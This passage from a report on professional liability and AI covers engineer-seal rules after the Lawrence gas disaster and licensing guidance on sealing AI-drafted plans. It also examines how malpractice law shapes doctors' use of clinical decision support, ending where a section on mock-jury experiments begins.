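When the department was drafting its rule, the gas companies worried most about a shortage of suitable engineers. The Massachusetts Society of Professional Engineers answered that the state had more than 15,000 licensed engineers. The companies replied that few of them knew a particular gas network well enough, that they had had limited success recruiting, and that a shortage could delay critical work. Delays can also be dangerous, because some of that work replaces ageing cast-iron mains. The department declined to take the shortage into account, although it accepted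 that some companies might struggle.

The department did compromise on details. The draft required a seal for any main or service pipe that crossed a road of two or more lanes. The companies objected that this covered most roads in the state and would add many seals without making anyone safer, and the department dropped the requirement.

Others doubted that a licence was the right test of skill. APGA (2019), the association of publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that knowledgeable people should approve construction drawings but disputed that a licence was the only way to prove knowledge. The Northeast Gas Association suggested that several layers of checks often do more for safety than one credentialed engineer. The Lawrence accident gives this argument some support, because the people who knew where the sensing lines ran never reviewed the plan, and a licensed engineer who had not consulted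 them could have sealed a plan with the same omission.

The companies also told the department that they had so far been able to meet the requirement for a seal, so it does not seem to have halted their work. This is their own account, and the department's order gives no figures on project times, costs or accidents before and after the law. Both sides argued largely from principle.

### Thirty-four other states

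In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that every other state with an exemption for gas projects remove it. It counted 31 such states and later corrected the number to 34. ENR, a construction magazine, quoted an NTSB official complaining that every state requires a licence to cut hair, while 31 let people design a gas system without one. The NTSB can only make recommendations and cannot force states to act. It wrote to the governors that autumn and asked for an update within 90 days, according to NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020).

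Virginia responded with a law that did not fully abolish the exemption. NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020) describes the act, which the governor approved in April 2020. Each gas pipeline project must now be assessed for material risk to the public, and a licensed engineer must be in responsible charge of any project that poses such a risk. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Licensed Professional Engineer to Exercise Responsible Charge over Certain Natural Gas Engineering* (2021) put these requirements into effect from January 2022.

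Other states had the same evidence but moved more slowly than Massachusetts, which acted within weeks of a disaster in its own towns. New York's Senate passed a bill on the same subject in May 2019, but the Assembly's version, *NY A06557* (2019), died after going to committee. The Senate had a new bill before it in 2021. In early 2020 Illinois and Maine were still working out how to respond to the NTSB. Two years later Walesh wrote in Machine Design that several states had removed the exemption or were considering it.

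### A convicted company, and little proof about the seal

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts pleaded guilty in 2020 to a felony under the federal pipeline safety law and paid a fine of about $53 million. Prosecutors used the 2015 notice as evidence that the company had known of the risk. They deferred the prosecution of NiSource, which agreed to sell the Massachusetts business. They charged no individual, so the liability stayed mainly with the company, as with the MAX.

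The Massachusetts case is good evidence that a legislature can make a seal compulsory quickly, but much weaker evidence that the seal prevents accidents. In 2018 the NTSB judged that a review by every department, combined with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. In its final report it claimed less for the seal alone, concluding that it would "illustrate" that a qualified person had approved the plans. The NTSB was more confident about a formal risk assessment, a method engineers have used since the 1950s to work through each way a system can fail, and concluded that it would have identified the error.

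The NTSB attributed the accident to weak engineering management and inadequate protection against high pressure, and did not list the exemption as a cause. Walesh went further, writing that the exemption "caused" the disaster.

Serious accidents are too rare for a count of them to show soon whether the seal requirement works. The NTSB's final report describes seven earlier accidents, all investigated by the agency since 1969, in which high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network. Only one of them, in East Boston in 1983, was in Massachusetts, so the 2018 accident was the state's second in 50 years. At that rate, the chance of going eight years without another such accident is about 73% even if the seal makes no difference. Lesser failures are more common. The report lists four on NiSource's networks in the previous 15 years that the NTSB did not investigate, including one in Longmeadow,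 Massachusetts, in January 2018. But debris in the regulators caused the Longmeadow failure, and a seal on construction plans would probably not have prevented it.

The gas companies made other safety changes at the same time. NiSource mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs and began to fit automatic pressure controls to every low-pressure network. Columbia Gas rebuilt the Merrimack Valley system to run at high pressure, with a regulator at each customer's meter. These changes protect households even when an engineer makes a mistake, so they would explain much of any decline in such accidents.

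A better test would be to count how often a sealing engineer finds an error and changes a plan before work starts. Under the 2021 rule, the companies must keep sealed plans and their supporting documents for as long as the pipe is in use, so the department may already have access to much of the necessary evidence.

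## Engineering plans drafted with AI and sealed by a licensed engineer

An AI program may have drafted part of a plan that needs an engineer's seal, as plans for complex gas projects now do in Massachusetts. Idaho's licensing board told its engineers in January 2026 that people across the country were using AI noticeably more to produce plans and technical analyses. Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, explain that only a human can hold an engineer's licence, so the program cannot certify its own work. They add that software companies disclaim all liability for the output in their terms of use. The engineer who seals the plan and her firm must therefore answer for any mistake.

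### What the licensing boards ask

North Carolina's licensing board (NCBELS) approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July 2025. They are more detailed than the texts in Idaho and Florida. An engineer who uses AI must supervise the work while it is under way as well as at the end, and must change or reject whatever is wrong. She must know the project and the tool's input data well enough to answer questions about the engineering decisions. She may give the tool only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and she must understand its results and be able to reproduce them without AI. She should not use it on a project outside her established competence. She must also keep records of the inputs, the outputs, her assessment of the tool and her checks, as evidence of responsible charge.

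Some of this is law, because a state rule forbids an engineer to seal work unless she was in responsible charge of it. The board derived from that rule the duties to supervise throughout and to be able to answer questions. The rule also limits her to her areas of competence. According to ethics training slides from NCDOT (2026), the state's transport department, the board can restrict her area of practice, order more education or make her retake an exam if she works outside those areas.

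The board bases its demands for verified data, reproducible results and detailed records on its own interpretation of broader duties, such as protecting the public. An engineer who ignored these demands would not automatically have broken the law, but she would have to persuade the same board that she had been in responsible charge.

North Carolina's requirement that engineers be able to reproduce AI results without AI could, if read literally, rule out some uses of the technology. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101* (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for Ontario's engineers, describes a model that estimates the remaining fatigue life of steel bridge members from strain gauges and inspection records. The guide says the engineer should find out what data trained the model, compare its estimates with known inspection results, check the safety factors and express the answer as a range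 before using her judgement. In North Carolina she would also have to reproduce the estimate without AI. A conventional fatigue calculation might well give a different number, and the state board, NCBELS, gives no guidance on how closely the two must match. Its chair, Brenda Moore, suggested in the *NC Bulletin* (2025) that engineers develop review methods with people who know AI software.

NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, adopted position statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. It says that licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must independently check its output before acting on it. They should also document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind a result. The statement is advisory, despite its repeated "must", and NCEES only urges state boards to write their own rules or guidelines. Idaho's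 board sent the statement to licensees with its letter *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and told them that the state had not adopted it into law or rule. In Canada, the Newfoundland and Labrador regulator, PEGNL, gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate use in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026).

Florida relies on a one-sentence rule from January 1993, Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), which makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use in their services. The rule is law, and under Florida Administrative Code's *Purpose* (2025) the board may treat a breach as grounds for discipline unless the circumstances justify the breach. Zana Raybon, the Florida board's executive director, wrote in October 2025 that AI can assist engineers but cannot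 replace their judgement or accountability. She also asked, without answering, whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. As of 5 October, the latest rule changes in FBPE's *Recent Updates to Florida Engineering Rules* (2026) include none on AI.

Florida's rule specifies who is responsible for a mistake but lets the engineer decide how to check the work, while North Carolina's board tries to prescribe the method as well. None of these American texts places any duty on the vendor.

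### The professional society's ethics opinions

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on hypothetical cases. It has no power over anyone's licence, but it has been applying the society's code of ethics to new software for more than three decades. In Case 90-6, it considered whether an engineer could ethically seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design software. It decided that she could seal documents prepared by her or by someone under her direction and control, but it wanted assurance that she was proficient with the software and knew its limits. In Case 98-3, an engineer ordered a design CD-ROM advertised by post and began offering to design and build facilities, despite having no experience with that work or the software. The board found this unethical.

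NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) summarises Case 24-02, the opinion on AI. In the case, an experienced environmental engineer has lost the mentor who used to review her drafts. She uses AI to write a report on a groundwater contaminant, and she uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to design changes to the site's infrastructure. She checks the report carefully against journal articles and searches it for copied phrases, but she gives the design only a cursory look. The client then finds that the design has misaligned dimensions and lacks safety features that local regulations require.

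The board judged the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but she had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and had not cited her technical sources. The board held that using AI for the design was not unethical in itself, but that sealing the result was unethical because she had not kept responsible charge of it.

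These verdicts do not fit easily with the society's own definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing a document after someone else has prepared it is not enough. The engineer gathered the material for the report and refined the prompts, but she spent most of her effort checking a finished draft, which the board compared with checking an intern's work. The acceptable report differed from the unacceptable design more in how thoroughly she checked it than in how early she became involved. If licensing boards reason the same way, the rule against sealing other people's finished work will be looser for AI drafts than its wording suggests.

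The opinion is also unclear about whether the engineer must tell the client that AI was used. In its discussion, the board said that AI had shaped the documents so much that the code's rule on giving credit called for disclosure. But in its conclusion, it found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose unless the contract requires it.

### Checking an AI-sized beam schedule

Suppose an AI tool has sized 40 steel floor beams for an office building, and an engineer has to decide whether to seal the beam schedule, the table on a structural drawing that lists every beam and its size. As Kassabian and Lim note, engineers have used software to size beams for years, but that software follows prescribed methods. They recommend that engineers check AI output as they would check a colleague's work, looking for blind spots and misplaced confidence.

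One of the beams spans 30 feet and supports a strip of floor 10 feet wide. The tool assumed a permanent load of 60 pounds per square foot, plus 50 for the people and furniture in an office. A standard American design method multiplies the permanent load by 1.2 and the other by 1.6 as a safety margin, so the beam must carry 10 × (72 + 80) = 1,520 pounds per foot. For a beam resting on a support at each end, the greatest bending moment is the load per foot times the span squared, divided by eight, or 171,000 foot-pounds. The tool did this arithmetic correctly and chose a common steel section, the W16×31, which can resist about 203,000 foot-pounds if the floor slab braces it.

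But the architect has since turned that part of the floor into a storage room, where the usual design load is 125 pounds per square foot instead of 50. The beam must now carry 2,720 pounds per foot and resist a bending moment of 306,000 foot-pounds, about 50% more than it can bear. Two of the 40 beams have this problem.

No board has published a ruling on a case like this. The last column below applies the NCEES conditions for sealing work and the North Carolina guidelines to this case.

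| What the engineer does | Does she find the error? | Does it count as responsible charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the loads and spans herself from the current architect's drawings before running the tool | Prevents it | Yes |
| Compares the loads the tool used with the drawings, room by room | Yes | Yes |
| Recalculates a sample of beams, taking the loads from the drawings | Only if the sample includes one of the two | Yes, if she chooses the sample with care |
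| Recalculates beams using the tool's own loads | No | Not by itself |
| Asks the tool to check its own schedule | Probably not | No, a rubber stamp |
| Reads down the finished schedule for odd sizes | No, because the size is a common one | No, a rubber stamp |

If she recalculates a random eight of the 40 beams, she has a 64% chance of missing both bad ones, so she should check the beams under unusual rooms first. Once she finds the error, she also has to enlarge the two beams and check the girders and columns that support them, because they carry the extra load too. She has to know the building to choose useful checks, and the tool does not save her the work of learning it.

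### Should the people who build the tool need a licence?

NSPE believes that people who develop AI for safety-critical uses should themselves meet licensing standards, a position consistent with its long campaign against the industrial exemption. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) goes further and would require anyone who builds commercial AI products to hold a licence. Sharma argues that AI engineers either do not know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to, while government is too slow and lawsuits against technology companies have mostly failed. A licensed profession could write its own technical standards and discipline its members, and it would act on design decisions before anyone was harmed.

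The United States has already tried voluntary licensing for software engineers. Texas began licensing them in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing the following year because it thought the idea premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. NCEES introduced a national licensing exam in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019.

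The low take-up is weak evidence against compulsory licensing, because the industrial exemption gave most programmers no reason to take the exam. The computer scientists' objection is more serious. Licensing assumes an agreed body of knowledge that an exam can test, but the methods for making AI reliable are still changing quickly. Responsible charge would also be hard to apply to AI, since no single engineer fully knows or controls how a large trained model behaves. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not even know that someone is using it to size beams.

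A licensed engineer working for the customer can partly make up for the vendor's programmers being unlicensed. NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), by society member Steve Yates, describes an accident at an Australian coal mine in 2023. Driverless trucks lost their connection to the central system, and an excavator operator got out of his cab. When the connection returned, a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. Yates wants engineers who approve such systems to ask how the machine behaves when the network fails, and to record a finding if the vendor has no answer. This would give the engineer some influence over the vendor, but only on projects that need a seal.

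### How far engineering firms use AI, and what holds them back

Estimates of how common AI is vary, partly because the surveys cover different groups and questions. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) cites a global survey by the software company Bluebeam, in which 27% of 1,000 people in architecture, engineering and construction used AI in their operations. In another vendor's survey, Mosaic's *The State of AI in A&E 2026* (2026), most of the 138 respondents used chatbots or similar assistants at work. *Engineering Firms Report Rebounding Economic Confidence, Accelerating AI Investment* (Jain, 2026) covers 628 executives of American engineering firms surveyed in January 2026. More of their firms were developing AI strategies than in earlier years, and over half were investing in specialist AI staff. None of these figures measures how often AI contributes to work that an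 engineer then seals.

Most of the obstacles people name are practical. Bluebeam's Jeff Sample blamed the use of paper, because AI needs digital data and 52% of the respondents still used paper during design. Unanet (2026), which also sells software to these firms, found that AI use had risen sharply among some 300 industry leaders but that confidence in their data had not kept up.

The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026) discusses liability more. The institute is the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, the trade association for engineering firms. It interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, public clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. Nearly all mentioned inaccurate output, but very few considered it the profession's greatest concern. Technology vendors and consultants put more weight on poor data. The lawyers and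 insurers said liability comes from failing to review AI's work properly, not from using AI, and the licensing officials insisted on active involvement throughout. Public clients cared little whether a firm used AI as long as the answer was right, although some clients have begun to add AI terms to their contracts.

Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common these views are, and a trade association has reason to present AI as manageable. Still, those interviewed treated liability as a reason to check AI's work, and many thought that failing to adopt AI might be the greater long-term risk. A couple expected that lawyers may one day ask an engineer why she did not use an AI review. Kassabian and Lim raised a similar possibility in 2024. If AI review became part of the standard of care, personal liability would push engineers towards using it.

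Insurers have not been much of a brake either. NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) cites a survey of liability insurers in which most underwriters did not yet take AI into account, though they had begun to ask firms how they supervise it. The market was competitive and favoured buyers. An engineer who checks AI's work carefully therefore probably pays much the same premium as one who does not, so more of the incentive to check has to come from the risk to her licence.

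### Has a board disciplined anyone over AI?

As of December 2026, no licensing board was known to have disciplined an engineer over the use of AI, though a case may have gone unreported. Boards can act without a rule specific to AI. *Case Study*, published by the engineer-training company PDH-Pro, describes an engineer whom several states punished for misusing a seal, though no AI was involved. One state issued a reprimand and a $5,000 fine, partly for sealing work that was not under the engineer's responsible charge. Oregon permanently revoked the engineer's licence for failing to supervise certified plans, not reporting the earlier discipline and ignoring the board's inquiries.

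Discipline is also slow. *Meeting of the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists* (BPELSG, 2026) shows that the California board completed 449 investigations in the year to June 2026 and referred only 17 for formal discipline. Its 29 final disciplinary decisions that year came an average of 841 days after the investigations opened. At that pace, a complaint received on the day North Carolina approved its AI guidelines would lead to a decision in about November 2027. An engineer who seals AI drawings without proper checks may never face a complaint unless a client notices a mistake or something fails.

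## Doctors and clinical decision support under malpractice law

Injured patients can sue their doctors, although doctors do not seal their decisions as engineers seal drawings. Clinical decision support software gives a clinician a flag, a risk score or a recommendation about a particular patient, such as a possible bleed on a brain scan or a suggested drug dose. Courts still judge malpractice by the standard of care, whether or not the doctor used software. As of mid-2024 no American court had squarely decided how a tool's advice affects whether a doctor met that standard, so legal scholars have had to reason from general principles.

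### Following the software or overruling it

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the best-known analysis. It distinguishes four outcomes, based on whether the tool is right or wrong and whether the doctor follows or rejects its advice. If she follows good advice or rejects bad advice, the patient is not harmed and has nothing to sue over. If she follows bad advice or rejects good advice, the patient may be harmed, and whether the doctor is liable depends on the treatment she gave.

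*Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) retells an example from that analysis. The standard dose of the cancer drug bevacizumab for ovarian cancer is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every three weeks. In the example, the software recommends 75 for a particular patient, and the doctor has to choose between the two doses.

| Outcome | The tool advised the standard dose | The tool advised the higher dose |
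|---|---|---|
| Tool right, doctor follows | No injury | No injury |
| Tool right, doctor rejects | Injury, probably liable | Injury, probably not liable |
| Tool wrong, doctor follows | Injury, probably not liable | Injury, probably liable |
| Tool wrong, doctor rejects | No injury | No injury |

When a patient is injured, the doctor is probably liable if she gave more than the standard dose, even if the software recommended it, and probably safe if she gave the standard dose, even if the software correctly recommended more. The software's advice may still serve as evidence. Dai and Singh assume that a patient will find it easier to sue a doctor who departed from standard care against the tool's advice, and harder if the tool supported the departure.

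A doctor who does not use decision support software is held to the same standard of care as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. The position in England is similar. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, tells clinicians to check an AI result as they would any other test result.

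### Why the pressure reverses

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a doctor's incentives. Suppose 100 patients have the same illness. The standard treatment is right for 60 of them and a newer one is right for the other 40, but the doctor cannot tell which patients need which treatment. The tool picks the right treatment for 80% of each group, and the wrong treatment always causes an injury.

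| What the doctor does | Patients injured | Injuries she may be liable for now | The same, if the tool's advice became the standard of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the standard treatment without consulting the tool | 40 | 0 | 0, or 32 if courts expect her to consult it |
| Consults the tool and follows it | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Consults the tool but gives everyone the standard treatment | 40 | 0 | 32 |

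A doctor who follows the tool injures half as many patients as one who ignores it. But the tool wrongly sends 12 patients to the newer treatment, and any of them could sue her successfully. If she ignores the tool, she is liable for none of the injuries. Once the tool's advice becomes the standard of care, she is not liable if she follows it but could face 32 claims if she overrules it.

There is no single date on which the standard of care starts to require doctors to use a tool. Courts hear expert witnesses and then decide what competent doctors do, and the answer can differ between specialties and between tools. Clearance by a regulator and guidelines from specialist societies count as evidence. Many states also protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. Doctors should therefore be able to follow a tool safely some years before it becomes risky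 to refuse one, because early users will form a respectable minority while most doctors still work without the tool, and those who refuse it will remain one for a while after most have adopted it.

Courts rarely require more of doctors than the profession's usual practice, but the Supreme Court of Washington did so in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). It found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Doctors do seem to respond when the legal standard changes. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) summarises work by Frakes, who found that rates of various treatments and tests changed substantially in states that replaced a local standard of care with a national one.

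The standard of care depends mostly on custom, so it screens out unvalidated automation only crudely. A doctor has the same legal reason to avoid a new tool whether good trials support it or nobody has tested it. Once most of her colleagues use the tool, she has a legal reason to use it too, even if it was never tested in trials.

### Consulting the tool when it is likely to agree

Dai and Singh built a mathematical model of a doctor's choice to consult a tool. The doctor in the model cares about the patient's health, her own income and the risk of a lawsuit. The tool's advice is informative but imperfect, an insurer pays her for consulting it, and a court can later see what it advised. Consulting it also has a downside for the patient, such as lost privacy or higher premiums.

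A doctor who cared only about patients would consult the tool when she was unsure. If the tool is right 80% of the time, and consulting it harms the patient by a tenth of the difference between a good and a bad outcome, she would use it when the chance that the standard treatment is right lies between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, the harm from consulting it would outweigh the benefit of its advice.

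A doctor who also cares about money and lawsuits may consult the tool when she is almost certain of the treatment, collect the fee and ignore the answer, because the tool will probably agree with her. When she is less certain, she may avoid it, since advice she doesn't take could help a patient sue her. Dai has said that doctors would overuse AI "when they expect it to agree with their assessment", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023).

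A more accurate tool can make a doctor more reluctant to consult it. Suppose she is confident that a nonstandard treatment is right and plans to give it regardless of the tool's advice. If she turns out to be wrong, an accurate tool will very probably have contradicted her, and the patient's lawyer can show this to the court. In the model, making the tool's advice the standard of care does not solve the problem, because doctors then avoid the tool less for some patients and more for others.

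These results come from assumptions, not data on what doctors do. They also depend on the doctor having a choice, and many hospitals run the software on every scan whether the doctor wants it or not. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who worked with a tool that flags brain bleeds. Only 29% recommended continuing to use it, and 20% thought it improved care, so it seems unlikely that most would have chosen it. About a third worried about their legal position when they overrode it.

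### Electronic fetal monitoring

Electronic fetal monitoring is an older technology that became customary without good evidence, and doctors often give fear of lawsuits as a reason. The monitor records a baby's heart rate continuously during labour so that staff can spot signs of oxygen shortage. The alternative is for a nurse or midwife to listen at regular intervals. American hospitals were already buying monitors when the first randomised trial was published in 1976. According to the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, monitors were used in 45% of American labours in 1980 and 85% in 2002.

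In a 2017 Cochrane review, Alfirevic and colleagues pooled 13 trials with more than 37,000 women that compared continuous monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour with listening at intervals. Continuous monitoring halved the rate of newborn seizures, which are rare. It made no clear difference to deaths or to cerebral palsy, the outcome that leads to many of the lawsuits, and it raised the rate of caesarean sections by about 63%. The trials were too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths.

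Hospitals face legal pressure to use electronic fetal monitors. Awards for birth injuries can be very large because the child may need care for life. The monitor also leaves a continuous trace, which expert witnesses can argue over years later, and a hospital that did not monitor would have to explain why. In 1999 Margaret Lent argued in the *Stanford Law Review* that, given the clinical trials, listening to the fetal heartbeat was both medically sounder and legally safer, but monitoring continued to spread.

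The role of fear of lawsuits in the spread is hard to measure, because hospitals had other reasons to buy monitors. One nurse can watch several monitors, whereas listening at the recommended intervals takes nearly one nurse for each woman in labour. Many obstetricians also believed that monitoring would prevent brain damage. Still, the threat of a lawsuit did not stop doctors from adopting an unvalidated device, and it gave them a reason to keep using it after the trials had disappointing results.

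### Damage caps and medical patents

Galasso and Luo studied the effect of liability on medical technology more systematically. Since the 1970s, many American states have capped damages for pain and suffering, which makes lawsuits less expensive for doctors and their insurers. These caps should increase invention if fear of lawsuits holds technology back, and reduce it if doctors buy new devices to protect themselves from lawsuits.

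The study matched American patents on medical instruments from 1985 to 2005 to the state where each inventor lived, and compared states before and after they introduced caps on malpractice damages. Patenting was about 14% lower where damages were capped, mostly from five years after the change. The effect was strongest in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and negligible in dentistry and optics. Caps made no difference to patenting of measuring instruments with no medical use, which they should not affect. They also did not affect the least cited or the most cited patents.

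This suggests that on average doctors' liability increased demand for new devices. But patents measure invention, and the link to what doctors bought comes from the paper's model. Much of the effect also came from practising doctors who patent their own ideas, and a doctor inventing a surgical instrument is in a very different position from a company training an AI model. The paper also cites research on heart patients in which caps reduced the use of angioplasty, a procedure to open blocked arteries, by roughly two percentage points but slightly increased bypass surgery. Liability can therefore affect which technology doctors choose as well as how much of it they use.

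Lawsuits against manufacturers seem to have a different effect. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* combines records of product liability suits with data on new products from leading medical device firms. After a suit, the defendant and other firms selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products. Their patenting did not slow, and the decline did not spread to other types of device. The two studies measure different things, so comparing them cannot show which kind of liability has the larger effect, but they suggest that suing the maker is more likely to delay a product than suing the doctor who uses it.

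### How many doctors use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, has surveyed doctors about AI three times. Its headline figure rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 and 81% in 2026. The AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) describes the 81% as doctors who use AI in their practices.

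The 81% figure in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covers "any awareness or use" of AI. It combines the 72% of physicians who named at least one AI application in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The 66% for 2024 likewise includes 18% who were unsure, an answer that the 2023 survey did not offer. Actual use therefore rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, with most of the growth after 2024.

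The 2026 survey ran in January and February, and 1,342 doctors answered the question about what they used AI for.

| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visits | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
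| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this use is paperwork. A doctor can check a draft note against her memory of the visit, and a clumsy sentence rarely injures anyone, although a wrong dose could. Only about one doctor in six used AI for diagnosis. Research summaries, the most common use, fall somewhere between paperwork and diagnosis. A doctor who reads an AI summary of the recommended treatment and then prescribes it relies on the software for a treatment decision. If the summary misstates the standard of care and she follows it, she is the one who has departed from the standard.

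Doctors say liability affects their willingness to adopt AI. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory changes that would make them more likely to adopt it, clear liability frameworks came top, with 31% ranking them first. Coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance was also among their main requirements for an AI tool. British family doctors raised similar worries in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*. One wrote that AI would be more welcome if the litigation risk were reduced or removed. Another feared that a patient would sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested", which is a reason to order more tests rather than to avoid AI.

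The AMA survey in which doctors said they wanted clearer rules also recorded a 24-point rise in their use of AI since 2024. Any profession would probably welcome less legal risk, so doctors' desire for less liability does not prove that liability limits their use of AI.

### Questions to the insurer, and claims so far

Requests for legal advice give some idea of what worries doctors when they have a real decision to make, and in Canada few of them are mainly about AI. The Canadian Medical Protective Association defends about 95% of the country's practising doctors and runs a legal advice helpline. For *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (2026), Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues, most of whom work for the association, searched its records from March 2023 to February 2025. Of 12,135 advice cases, 46 were mainly about AI, or fewer than one in 250. The number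 barely grew, from 22 in 2023 to 24 in 2024, and there were none in the first two months of 2025.

Family doctors accounted for 40 of the 46 cases. Most asked about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. The callers wanted to know whether patients had to consent, who owned the recordings, whether data could leave Canada and whether the vendor's contract would protect them after an error. Only a few asked about diagnostic tools.

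Mostafapour and colleagues conclude that legal exposure remains a significant deterrent to adoption. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because many callers already planned to use a tool and wanted to know how to do it safely. Doctors who had decided against AI had no reason to call. The researchers also worked from advisers' written summaries, which naturally emphasise legal risk, and few callers were hospital specialists.

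Claims are also scarce so far. NHS Resolution's guidance describes AI as "relatively novel from a claims perspective". A September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. In the United States, Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* cited insurers' figures showing 14% more AI-related claims in 2024 than in 2022. The increase is hard to interpret without the number of claims in 2022, and injured patients often take years to sue.

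The scope for future claims is large. Candello (2025), a national database of American malpractice cases, recorded more than 12,000 diagnosis-related cases that closed between 2015 and 2024. They cost about $4 billion, or roughly $330,000 each. AI could prevent some diagnostic errors, so wider use might reduce the total even as claims involving AI increase.

Who pays compensation depends on the country and the doctor's employer. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the NHS body that treated them far more often than the AI developer. Its scheme covers claims even when staff use AI outside approved processes, but it does not pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence. An NHS hospital doctor therefore has more to fear from professional discipline than from a large bill. Sokol reports that the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, has already received referrals over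 misuse of AI.

American hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of their employees, which includes most nurses. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so a patient may have to sue the doctor personally or show that the hospital presented her as its own. Even when insurance pays, a claim takes up the doctor's time and damages her reputation. Galasso and Luo cite a study of 40,916 insured doctors, which found that the average doctor spends almost 51 months of a 40-year career with an unresolved claim. Hospitals also check a national database of malpractice payments when they hire.

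Liability may be slowing the use of AI agents that act with little supervision, though the pressure falls mainly on hospitals. In October, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quoted Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" between health systems and AI developers over who will be responsible for such agents. He said that healthcare providers remain liable in most states and that the hospitals he speaks to are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks. Unlike many individual doctors, a hospital can refuse to buy a system. In November the AMA called for laws to shield doctors when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

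Doctors may also come under pressure from juries before customary practice changes. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported that researchers had found that doctors who disagree with AI are at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

### Reading the adoption figures

In the AMA's figures, doctors use AI most for paperwork, where lawsuits are rare, and least for diagnosis, where lawsuits are common and expensive. Personal liability could explain this pattern, but it could also arise because an AI scribe saves time with every patient, while diagnostic software often needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration and covers only some specialties.

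The growth rates also give no sign that doctors are holding back most where their legal risk is highest. The share of doctors using AI for diagnosis rose by about 40% between 2024 and 2026, compared with 33% for billing and visit documentation and 29% for translation. The share using it for research summaries, which can influence treatment, tripled. These comparisons are rough because the 2026 edition of the survey listed two more uses and counted some incomplete responses.

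The larger problem is that the survey has no comparison group. Every doctor in the AMA's sample works under some form of malpractice law, so researchers cannot tell from it how many would use AI for diagnosis without that law. The military hospitals that Frakes and Gruber studied could provide a comparison, if researchers could obtain data on the software used there. The AMA could more easily compare doctors' use of AI in the states that cap damages for pain and suffering, about half of the total, with use in the other states, because it records where each doctor practises.

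With 1,342 doctors split evenly between states with and without caps, a difference in diagnostic use of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Caps also reduce a doctor's liability but don't remove it. The AMA would probably need a bigger survey, and would have to ask doctors how carefully they check the software's advice as well as whether they use it.

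## Mock-jury experiments on radiologists who use AI

Unlike the AMA's survey, mock-jury experiments have comparison groups, but they measure how people judge doctors, not how doctors practise. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, ran two such experiments with Grayson Baird and other colleagues. Participants judged a radiologist who had missed something serious. They were harshest when the radiologist had overridden an AI tool that flagged the problem.

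### Five versions of the same mistake

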